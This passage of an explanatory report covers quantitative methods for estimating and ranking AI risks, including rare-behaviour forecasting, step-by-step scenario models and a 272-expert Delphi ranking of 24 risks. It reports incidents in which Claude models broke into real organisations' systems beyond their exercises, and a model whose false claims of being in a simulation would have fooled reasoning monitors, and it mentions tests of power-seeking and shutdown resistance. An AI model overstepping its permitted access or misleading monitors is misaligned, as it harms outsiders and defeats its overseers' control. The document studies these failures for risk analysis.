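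Precursors are useful only if someone notices them. When Anthropic contacted the organisations affected by the first three incidents, the two it could reach had not detected the break-ins. The company also tested monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. They would have missed Claude Mythos 5's attack because the model's claims to be in a simulation misled them. Such monitors would undercount incidents in which a model has a convincing but false account of what it is doing.

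An analyst also has to decide which more serious failure the incidents are precursors to. Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with one another, hid what they had done or pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. The incidents are therefore much better evidence about agents that overstep their limits while working on a task than about agents that deliberately escape human control. Using the same count for both failures would make the evidence on deliberate escape look much stronger than it is.

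### From common behaviours to rare ones

A zero-failure bound counts every clean test equally, even if some came much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one on the thousandth try. The researchers measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a larger set of queries.

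Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. The researchers expected its logarithm to follow a power law when $n$ is large:

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate $c$ and $k$ by fitting a straight line, on suitable scales, to the ten highest values in the test.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, or $10^{-4}$, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 1,000, or $10^{-3}$. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the exponent from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. If the power law holds, each further tenfold increase reduces it by a quarter again, to 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore produce the behaviour about $10^{-1.69}$, or 2%, of the time, even though the testers might not have seen a single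 failure.

Many queries that are each unlikely to produce the behaviour can together make it likely. If 100,000 queries each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing it, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Besides the risk from the worst query, Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk by combining the chances of all the queries.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They usually measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of answers but does not count other wordings. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72%.

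The rest of the forecasts could be badly wrong. The average error across settings was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72% of those same forecasts were within one power of ten, the others must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of more than 3,000. The average absolute error was under two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny, but the difference between one in a million and one in a thousand can matter a great deal in a ranking.

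The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which inferred the extremes from the average and spread of all the queries, underestimated it in 72%. Typical queries were a poor guide to the most dangerous ones, just as typical accidents are a poor guide to average harm when the tail is heavy. Overestimating is usually the safer mistake when testing a system, but it can distort a ranking if analysts use this method for only some of the hazards.

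The researchers also forecast answers to multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, resist being shut down or move its own code elsewhere. They varied the standing instructions that developers give a model, such as telling it to act as a health or sales assistant. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points on questions where no instruction in the small test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, the cases where developers would most need a forecast. A model's choice on a questionnaire may also differ from what it does when it has real tools.

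All these tests used Claude models from 2024, and the larger set of queries was at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller one. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would need to extrapolate a thousand times further. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to such scales, but nobody has enough test data to check this directly. Their test queries also came from the same source as the queries they forecast, whereas attackers change their approach and ordinary users find new uses for a model. If attackers find a new way around a model's safeguards, developers may learn nothing about it from the old queries.

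### Breaking a failure into steps

Aviation engineers have long dealt with failures too rare to measure by testing. US rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with the rule of three would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years of flying by one aircraft. Engineers can instead break an accident into steps and estimate the probability of each one separately.

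Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt this approach to AI. They work mainly at SaferAI, a research organisation, and calculate risk as

$$\text{risk} = \text{frequency} \times P(\text{sequence}) \times \text{harm}$$

Frequency is how often something starts the sequence of events, and $P(\text{sequence})$ is the chance that every step then follows. The method has six steps:

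1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the area of risk.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the total harm.

Suppose that 200 hospitals use an AI system to order medicines, and that 10,000 orders a year are unusual enough to confuse it. The estimates are:

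| Quantity | Middle estimate |
|---|---|
| Unusual orders a year | 10,000 |
| Chance that the AI system makes a dangerous mistake | 2% |
| Chance that an automatic check misses it | 10% |
| Chance that a pharmacist then misses it too | 5% |
| Patients harmed by each mistake that gets through | 3 |

The expected number of patients harmed is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 3 = 3 a year. If staff ordering without AI would make half as many dangerous mistakes, 1.5 patients a year would be harmed anyway, and the AI system adds the other 1.5. A ranking of AI hazards should use only the added harm.

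### Asking experts for ranges

Nobody knows the probabilities in the table exactly, so Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range. They use a modified Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their disagreements and then revise. The analysts turn each answer into a distribution. For probabilities they use a Beta distribution, which allows only values between 0 and 1, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). They then run a separate Monte Carlo simulation for each expert and pool the results, so that the experts' disagreements aren't averaged away at the start.

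In the hospital example, suppose each of the three probability estimates has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value, and that the errors are multiplicative and independent. The simulation would give a 90% range of about 0.4 to 20 patients a year. The mean, which is the figure to use for expected harm, would be about 6, twice the middle estimate.

That range assumes that an expert who is too optimistic about one step is no more likely to be too optimistic about the others. If the same optimism affects all three estimates equally, the range widens to roughly 0.1 to 80 patients, and the mean rises to about 22.

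The method also needs a link between test scores and real events. A pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked experts to estimate a probability in a cyber risk model for different scores on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The baseline without AI was 25%. The experts thought that the language models of the time would help attackers slightly, and that models able to solve the whole benchmark would help them meaningfully. With such a link, analysts can use a new model's score to update a risk estimate without interviewing experts again. But once models solve every problem in a benchmark, their scores can't rise, so the estimate stops changing even if the models continue to improve.

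### Nine models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the expected annual damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. They based each estimate on the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. They estimated that AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage for seven of the nine. The estimates were significantly higher for a future AI system that could reliably solve every problem in two benchmarks.

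No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the nine models, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI. An analysis that considered only attack success rates would therefore miss much of the estimated harm, because AI may also increase the number of attackers and attempts.

The human evidence behind these results is thin. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in the Delphi study, but it covered only one of the nine kinds of attack. For larger-scale estimation, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. In the scenario both groups assessed, the models' probability estimates were close to the human ones. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, differed more and were often lower. The models also reported higher confidence than the humans,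 especially about more capable AI.

Agreement between language models and people is a limited test, because both could be wrong. A better test would compare the predicted increases with later records of attacks and losses. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them partly so that experts could find where they disagree, and a number is more useful for that than a statement that AI "significantly" increases the risk.

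### Coarse bands

Murray and colleagues' method paper also describes a less precise alternative, which Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in 2025. Instead of exact probabilities, it uses bands that each cover a wide range of odds, and it combines them with levels of severity in a ten-level risk matrix. The suggested formula is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

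The vertical bar means "given that". If the three probabilities are 50%, 10% and 2%, the answer is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000.

Probability bands are about as precise as most of the evidence allows. An expert who cannot choose between 1 in 300 and 1 in 700 may still be confident that the answer is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. But bands, like other risk matrices, suffer from range compression, which means that quite different chances, such as 1 in 110 and 1 in 900, fall in the same band.

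The formula also has no term for how often people try to misuse the capability, so it needs a stated period and population before anyone can use it to rank hazards. It doesn't fit accidents well either. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude broke into real systems even though nobody was misusing it. A detailed model of each step suits such cases better, and analysts can report its result as a band if the inputs are too uncertain for a more exact figure.

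### When steps depend on one another

The hospital calculation used the average chance that each safeguard misses a mistake. Suppose that one mistake in ten looks plausible. The automatic check misses 82% of those and the pharmacist misses 41%. For the other mistakes, which are obvious, the figures are 2% and 1%. The averages are still 10% and 5%, as in the table. But the chance that both safeguards miss a mistake is

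$$0.1 \times 0.82 \times 0.41 + 0.9 \times 0.02 \times 0.01 \approx 0.034$$

This is almost seven times the 0.005 from multiplying the averages. The expected harm rises from 3 patients a year to about 20, because the mistakes that get past the automatic check are mostly ones that pharmacists also miss.

The table has an entry for the right quantity, the chance that the pharmacist misses a mistake *after* the check has missed it. The correct value is about 34%, but an expert could easily enter 5%, the pharmacist's overall miss rate. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observe that published work on AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. They recommend tools such as Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of one event depends on others. These tools help analysts track the dependencies, but someone still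 has to estimate their strength.

AI systems make this problem worse in at least two ways. Companies often use one AI model to monitor another, and both may have the same blind spots. An AI agent can also try again when a step fails. If it has a 30% chance of completing a step and can make five independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 83%. It may also find a different route, as the models did on Zero Energy, where AISI had not planted an alternative. A scenario model that allows only one attempt by one route would then underestimate the probability.

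Estimates can also change with the number of steps into which analysts divide a failure. Four steps with a 50% chance each give a total of about 6%. If analysts split each step in two and experts give every smaller step a 60% chance, the total falls to 1.7%. Each smaller step would need a chance of about 71% to match the original estimate, but few people would notice the inconsistency. Analysts can catch this mistake with little effort by also asking experts for the probability of the whole sequence and investigating any large difference.

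### Pressures on an AI system

Ecologists estimate harm to an ecosystem by identifying each pressure on it, then judging how exposed the ecosystem is to that pressure and what effect the pressure has. The same approach can work for an AI failure that has never happened, as long as the pressures that make it more likely are already common. For an AI agent, these might include a task it cannot complete by permitted means, unclear limits on what it may use or change, and access to systems it does not need.

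AI researchers can measure the effect of a pressure by experiment. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of the fictional target in its exercise. Anthropic replayed the point at which it found the company, changing one piece of information at a time:

| Change to the transcript | Only viewed or read data | More serious actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
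| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record showing that the company was real | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, while a notice forbidding access cut the rate of the more serious actions to a tenth. Doubt about what it was allowed to do seems to have been the main pressure on this model. All the percentages are multiples of 1/48, so each version probably had 48 replays. If so, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6% even for the operator's note.

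The next step is to estimate exposure. Suppose a company gives AI agents a million tasks a year, and in 0.1% of them an agent cannot finish by permitted means but can reach someone else's system. That is 1,000 exposures a year. At Claude Opus 4.7's rates, agents would act against outsiders' systems about 690 times a year without a warning, about 230 times with a notice on those systems, and at most about 60 times with an explicit ban from the operator. These rates come from one moment in one transcript, so they probably would not apply to other tasks. Measuring them for a range of tasks and models would improve the estimate.

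Exposure is often easier to measure than the failure itself. A company can search its records for impossible tasks and unnecessary access without waiting for an agent to do harm. It can then reduce both and check whether the number of exposures has fallen.

Adding up the effects of separate pressures, as ecologists often do, could produce misleading estimates for these failures. Anthropic's incidents combined an open connection, a hacking task and a failure to say which systems were off limits. An agent with an open connection and a simple bookkeeping task might almost never attack anyone. Analysts would therefore need to estimate exposure to dangerous combinations as well as to each pressure.

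### Failures that nobody listed

A scenario model omits the harm from any scenario left out of it. Touzet and colleagues note that published sets of AI scenarios usually cover a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and often do not trace the full path from hazard to harm. Adding their results together would therefore give too low a total, unless the scenarios overlapped and the double counting made up for the gaps.

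Testing can also miss failures that have no precedent. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested Claude on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real. It has since added one. The company had already seen milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning, but not in this situation. Broad categories such as "agent exceeds its authority" are more likely than narrow ones to cover the next unexpected failure, but experts find it harder to estimate their probability.

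Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category at least makes the omission visible. When there is a record of incidents, the Good–Turing method can roughly estimate the category's size as the chance that the next incident will be of a new type. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If a company has recorded 40 incidents and six types have occurred only once, the chance is 6/40, or 15%. The estimate depends on how finely the company divides its types, and it doesn't measure severity, so a rare new type could do more harm than all the familiar ones together.

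Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse harms, such as labour market disruption, that build up through many connected effects. No single event starts these harms, so there is no clear frequency to put into the formula. To compare them with cyberattacks and accidents, researchers have instead asked experts to rate broad categories of AI risk.

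## The 2025 expert ranking of 24 AI risks

In a Delphi study in late 2025, 272 specialists rated 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). They gave estimates for each category as a whole, without breaking it into steps that others could check separately.

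### How the experts rated the risks

The researchers, mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, took their 24 categories from an earlier review that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. They sought experts with at least two years' relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. They emailed 826 people from their own database and from participants' recommendations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, for which the researchers have no response rate. The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were in Europe or North America. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine reported working for a frontier AI company.

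In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them in writing. In October and November they saw the spread of everyone's ratings, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. The three rounds took place online, and 214 people (79%) completed all three.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. According to MIT FutureTech, the points represented how likely each level of harm was to result from that risk over the next five years. An expert who gave 20 points to "catastrophic" put the chance of catastrophic harm at 20%.

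A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The full scale described ten kinds of harm at each level. Experts answered once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

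The experts also rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility for acting to governments, regulators, standards bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. The severity ranking does not use these ratings.

### The five most severe risks

These are the results for business as usual:

| Risk | Raters | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
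|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems whose abilities, such as deception or weapons design, could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the system's own aims. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to carry out attacks. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers only falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, because the study puts deliberate disinformation in a separate category.

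The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the experts. Each interval therefore shows how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts, but not how far all of them might be from the truth. If every expert gave the same wrong answer, the interval would have zero width.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, the combined chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The experts did not estimate the combined chance, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers advise against combining the figures.

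With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The ranking by chance of catastrophe also changed, with competitive dynamics falling by about ten percentage points to 7%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12% each) stayed above 10%, as did inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation (11% each). The researchers described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The drop for competitive dynamics could mean that experts think races are easy to restrain, or that they took "pragmatic" to include an agreement between governments. The study did not measure how easy each risk is to reduce.

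### From mean severity to expected harm

Saeri and colleagues rank the risks by mean severity, which they get by numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and averaging:

$$\text{mean severity} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of level $k$. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which the probabilities, from negligible to catastrophic, are 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, so the mean severity is 2.55.

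The formula looks like the one for expected harm, but the level numbers are ordinal scores, not amounts of harm. Estimating expected harm requires a value for each level. The table below lists the ranges from the study's scale for financial losses, with a middle value for each in the last column. For most levels, this is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range, which is as many times larger than the bottom as it is smaller than the top. The lowest level has no bottom, so the table uses $1,000.

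| Level | Deaths or injuries | Financial loss | Value used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000–$1 million | $100,000 |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 deaths | $1 million–$100 million | $10 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | $1 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion–$10 trillion or more | $1 trillion |

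With these values, the expected loss in MIT FutureTech's example is about $50.2 billion, of which $50 billion comes from the 5% chance of catastrophe.

Mean severity treats the step from level 4 to level 5 as equal to the step from level 1 to level 2, although the former adds $999 billion in losses and the latter $99,000. If an expert moves ten percentage points of probability from negligible to severe, mean severity rises by 0.3 and the expected loss by $0.1 billion. Moving ten points from substantial to catastrophic instead raises mean severity by only 0.2 but raises the expected loss by $100 billion.

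Dangerous capabilities and false information have nearly the same mean severity, 3.49 and 3.44, although their chances of catastrophe are 21.5% and 12.8%. Excluding catastrophe, the average severity is about 3.08 for dangerous capabilities and 3.21 for false information. Experts thought false information more likely to do substantial or severe harm, which almost offsets its lower chance of catastrophe in the mean severity but hardly does so in dollars. The expected losses are about $215 billion for dangerous capabilities and $128 billion for false information, a ratio of 1.7.

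The same conversion changes the order of the list. Saeri and colleagues also give enough information to estimate figures for AI misalignment (systems acting against human goals) and governance failure. For environmental harm, the trade news site PPC Land reports a 17% chance of catastrophe, but this figure is a little less reliable than the others because the same article gets the experts' top concern wrong.

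| Risk | Place by mean severity | Expected loss over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Joint 1st | $215 billion |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Joint 1st | $210 billion |
| Power centralisation | 4th | $180 billion |
| AI misalignment | Outside the top five | About $170 billion |
| Environmental harm | Outside the top five | About $170 billion |
| Competitive dynamics | Joint 1st | $166 billion |
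| Governance failure | Outside the top five | About $140 billion |
| False information | 5th | $128 billion |

False information falls from fifth to eighth at best, because some of the 16 risks not in the table may also rank above it. Competitive dynamics drops from a tie for first to roughly level with misalignment and environmental harm. The differences among those three are far too small to be meaningful.

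The amounts assume that every kind of harm can be expressed in dollars and that a catastrophe costs $1 trillion whichever risk causes it, so they should not be read as forecasts. Because catastrophes make up most of the sum, the conversion in effect ranks the risks by their chance of catastrophe. If a false-information catastrophe typically cost 1.7 times as much as one from dangerous capabilities, the two risks would tie. Nobody asked the experts how large a catastrophe each risk would cause, and the top level includes losses that differ by a factor of 100 or more.

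The values within each level matter less. The assumptions that most favour ranking false information above dangerous capabilities are that every catastrophe costs only $100 billion and every severe outcome costs the maximum of $10 billion. Even then, the expected loss from false information is under $20 billion, while that from dangerous capabilities is at least $21.5 billion. Thompson, one of the study's authors, gives a different version of the scale in the talk *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, with severe losses of up to $100 billion. On that scale, a severe outcome could cost nearly as much as a catastrophe, so the order could reverse.

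Mean severity describes a typical outcome. Most severity levels are about 100 times as costly as the one below, so averaging the level numbers is similar to averaging the logarithms of the losses. A score of 3.49 corresponds to roughly $100 million. The expected loss for dangerous capabilities is more than 2,000 times larger because it depends on the worst outcomes. A company planning for ordinary incidents might reasonably prefer the typical figure, but a government trying to limit total harm should use the expected loss.

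### What worries the experts most

The study also measured concern. Experts could choose up to three risks that most worried them for the next five years, and this time they could choose from all 24, including those outside their expertise. The most common choices were:

| Risk | Chosen by | Place by mean severity |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | Joint 1st |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% | 4th |
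| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | Outside the top five |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | Outside the top five |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | Joint 1st |

("Loss of consensus reality" means that AI-generated misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts.)

The percentages are consistent with a total of 213 respondents, which would mean that 57, 50, 47, 46 and 46 people listed the top five risks. Third place would then be only one person ahead of fifth. Choices also varied widely, with almost three quarters of respondents leaving even the leading risk off their lists.

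Overreliance on AI showed the clearest difference between concern and estimated harm, ranking eighth among the top concerns but 20th by severity. The category includes becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots and trusting AI when it is unsafe to do so, such as in a medical emergency.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because risks outside a person's own field are more salient, or because experts care about something the severity scale doesn't capture. Different groups did answer the two questions, since only the 111 people who claimed expertise in overreliance rated its severity. Anyone could use the published data to check whether those 111 chose overreliance as a top concern less often than the others did. If they chose it just as often, salience would be a poor explanation.

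The comments partly support the second reason. One expert who chose overreliance described a gradual loss of human judgement that would reinforce itself and be very hard to reverse. The severity scale covers deaths, money, privacy, rights and democracy, but not the loss of people's ability to think for themselves. An expert could therefore give overreliance a low severity score and still consider it one of the three most worrying risks.

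Counting how many experts chose a risk also doesn't measure its severity. Nobody would choose a risk that every expert considered the fourth most worrying, while one that alarmed a quarter of the panel and left the rest indifferent would rank near the top. For these reasons, the gap is not good evidence that the experts worry irrationally, but it does show that concern and estimated harm can differ even among specialists, who had information about both.

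### Who took part

People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. A survey of 111 AI experts in Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives some idea of how large that difference could be. Participants rated their agreement with the statement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57.

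The gap is large, but the safety group was very small. All its averages are multiples of one seventh, so it probably contained about seven people, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded. The other participants doubted that catastrophe was likely but still took the risk seriously, since 77% of all participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field also cites a much larger survey of AI researchers, in which roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. That survey asked about different outcomes over a different period, but it suggests that safety specialists aren't the only researchers who give such estimates.

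Different groups of experts rated different risks in the Delphi study, so differences between the groups could distort the ranking. If people who study weapons are more pessimistic by temperament than people who study discrimination, weapons will rank too high. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing two risks using only the experts who rated both. If every rater overstated the chance of catastrophe by the same factor, the estimates would be too high but the order would still be right.

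The answer format could also have raised the lowest estimates. An expert with no idea what to expect might spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, putting 20 on catastrophe. If a quarter of raters did this and everyone else gave catastrophe no points, the average would be 5%. All 24 risks stayed at or above 5% even with mitigations, including risks that few people associate with mass death. The averages do not show whether anyone did this, but the claim that every risk has at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe deserves less weight than the differences between risks.

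Averages can also hide strong disagreement. If a fifth of raters gave dangerous capabilities an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest gave it 7%, the average would be about 21.6%, close to the published figure. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about catastrophes, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. The middle estimates were much closer together.

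### Unequal harms

The severity scale puts a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and "authoritarian lock-in" on the same level. Saeri and colleagues concede that these may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

The dollar value implied for each death also changes from level to level. The substantial level ends at 99 deaths or $100 million, which is about $1 million per death. The severe level ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. The catastrophic level begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. An expert who thinks mainly about money will therefore rate a risk as catastrophic at a much lower level of harm than one who thinks about deaths, unless a life is worth only $100,000.

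One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even if society benefited overall. On the study's scale, that loss is as bad as a million deaths. Another participant treated losses of $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because they add up to $100 billion in five years, and argued that losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks and financial scams already exceed that annual threshold.

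The scale had no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. After a pilot with six experts, the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already did more than $10 billion of damage in a year, but they left the top of the severe level at $10 billion. One participant asked where to put a loss that fell in the gap. Thompson's version closes the gap by rounding unclear cases down.

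A ranking by expected deaths alone could look very different. For example, a race between companies could easily cost $100 billion without killing a million people. The experts gave only one set of probabilities for all ten kinds of harm, so nobody can separate the expected deaths from the financial losses.

### Overlapping risks and the missing baseline

The categories overlap. The researchers acknowledge that a terrorist who uses AI to design a biological weapon belongs under dangerous capabilities as well as under weapons and cyberattacks. The results for these two categories, 21.5% and 21.0%, may be similar partly because the experts imagined the same disasters for both.

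Competitive dynamics and governance failure are harder to rank because they mostly do harm by making other risks worse. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an interview with Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. One participant gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, reasoning that it directly causes racing and unsafe releases. Another considered lack of transparency hardly a risk at all because other categories already covered its consequences. These two participants could expect the same future and still give very different answers, depending on whether they attribute harm to its cause or to its final form.

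Counting a catastrophe under several categories is acceptable if every rater does it the same way. The definitions did not require this consistency, so the ranking of causes such as competition against direct threats such as cyberattacks is one of the least reliable parts of the list.

In June 2026 Vasco Grilo, commenting on the study's announcement, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), asked how much the experts' probabilities would change if they covered all sources of harm and not only AI. If they would hardly change, Grilo suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, and experts might associate it with them because AI is becoming part of almost everything.

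This criticism has some force. At least one participant asked during the study whether to count total harm or only the difference from a world without AI. Another counted all cyberattacks in which AI plays a part, although many would have happened anyway. Suppose cyberattacks would have a 15% chance of causing a $100 billion loss without AI and a 21% chance with it. AI would then add six percentage points. Misalignment, which hardly exists as a risk without AI, would keep nearly all of its 17%. Subtracting the baseline could therefore put misalignment well above weapons and cyberattacks. The 15% is invented, and the study gives no way to estimate the real figure.

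### Experts and forecasters

The experts' figures are much higher than those from forecasting tournaments, in which participants estimate the chances of future events and try to persuade one another. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The experts' 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone is about 60 times the higher estimate and over 2,000 times the lower one.

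Much of the difference comes from how the studies defined a catastrophe. One of the tournaments counted an event only if it killed about 800 million people, whereas the Delphi study required one million deaths or an equivalent loss of another kind. If the probability of a disaster fell to between a quarter and a fourteenth each time the number of deaths rose tenfold, a 21.5% chance of a million deaths would become a 0.35% to 0.01% chance of 800 million. Many real hazards become less likely at roughly that rate as the death toll rises. Financial losses alone could also qualify an event as catastrophic in the Delphi study, so the experts' estimate for a million deaths was probably below 21.5%, which narrows the gap further.

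The definition may not explain all of it. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than *superforecasters* (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) do. They chose domain experts anyway, because comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They also say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, citing a question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That comparison is only weak support, because a thousand deaths is a far lower threshold than a million.

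Superforecasters have a good record on many subjects, but recently not on AI. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

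These results are a good reason not to assume that the tournament figures are correct and the experts' are exaggerated, because forecasters who expected weaker AI would also have expected less harm from it. But Todd scored forecasts of AI progress, not disasters. Someone can underestimate how well AI does mathematics and still be right that a catastrophe is unlikely, because harm also depends on safeguards, how people use AI and how well institutions respond.

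The Delphi experts may have underestimated progress as well. They finished their ratings in November 2025, before the break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 and before any model had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network. If they answered again now, they might well raise their estimates for cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities more than those for, say, discrimination, which could change the ranking.

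### Records of AI incidents

Records of past harm offer a check that doesn't depend on forecasts. The Delphi researchers also run a tracker that classifies more than 1,400 reported incidents by the same 24 categories, according to MIT Sloan. Thompson says the number of related incidents is growing rapidly, but warns that most incidents of harm from AI go unreported.

Incident counts can easily rank risks in the wrong order. For example, if AI is involved in 1,000 scams and 20 wrongful arrests, and the database records 1% of the scams and 50% of the arrests, it will show ten of each, although there were 50 times as many scams. Fraud victims may be too embarrassed to report the crime or may not realise that AI was involved, while journalists are likely to cover a wrongful arrest. Some organisations never notice the harm, as with some of the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

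A rising count can likewise reflect more harm, wider use of AI or more attention from reporters. A count also gives one fake video the same weight as an attack that closes a hospital, so ranking the categories by harm would require an estimate of severity even if the records were complete.

Incident records are most useful for familiar harms such as fraud, discrimination and privacy violations, which Saeri and colleagues say are already happening. They can also partly support the high ranking of weapons and cyberattacks, because cybercrime already causes large, measurable losses, although AI accounts for only some of them.

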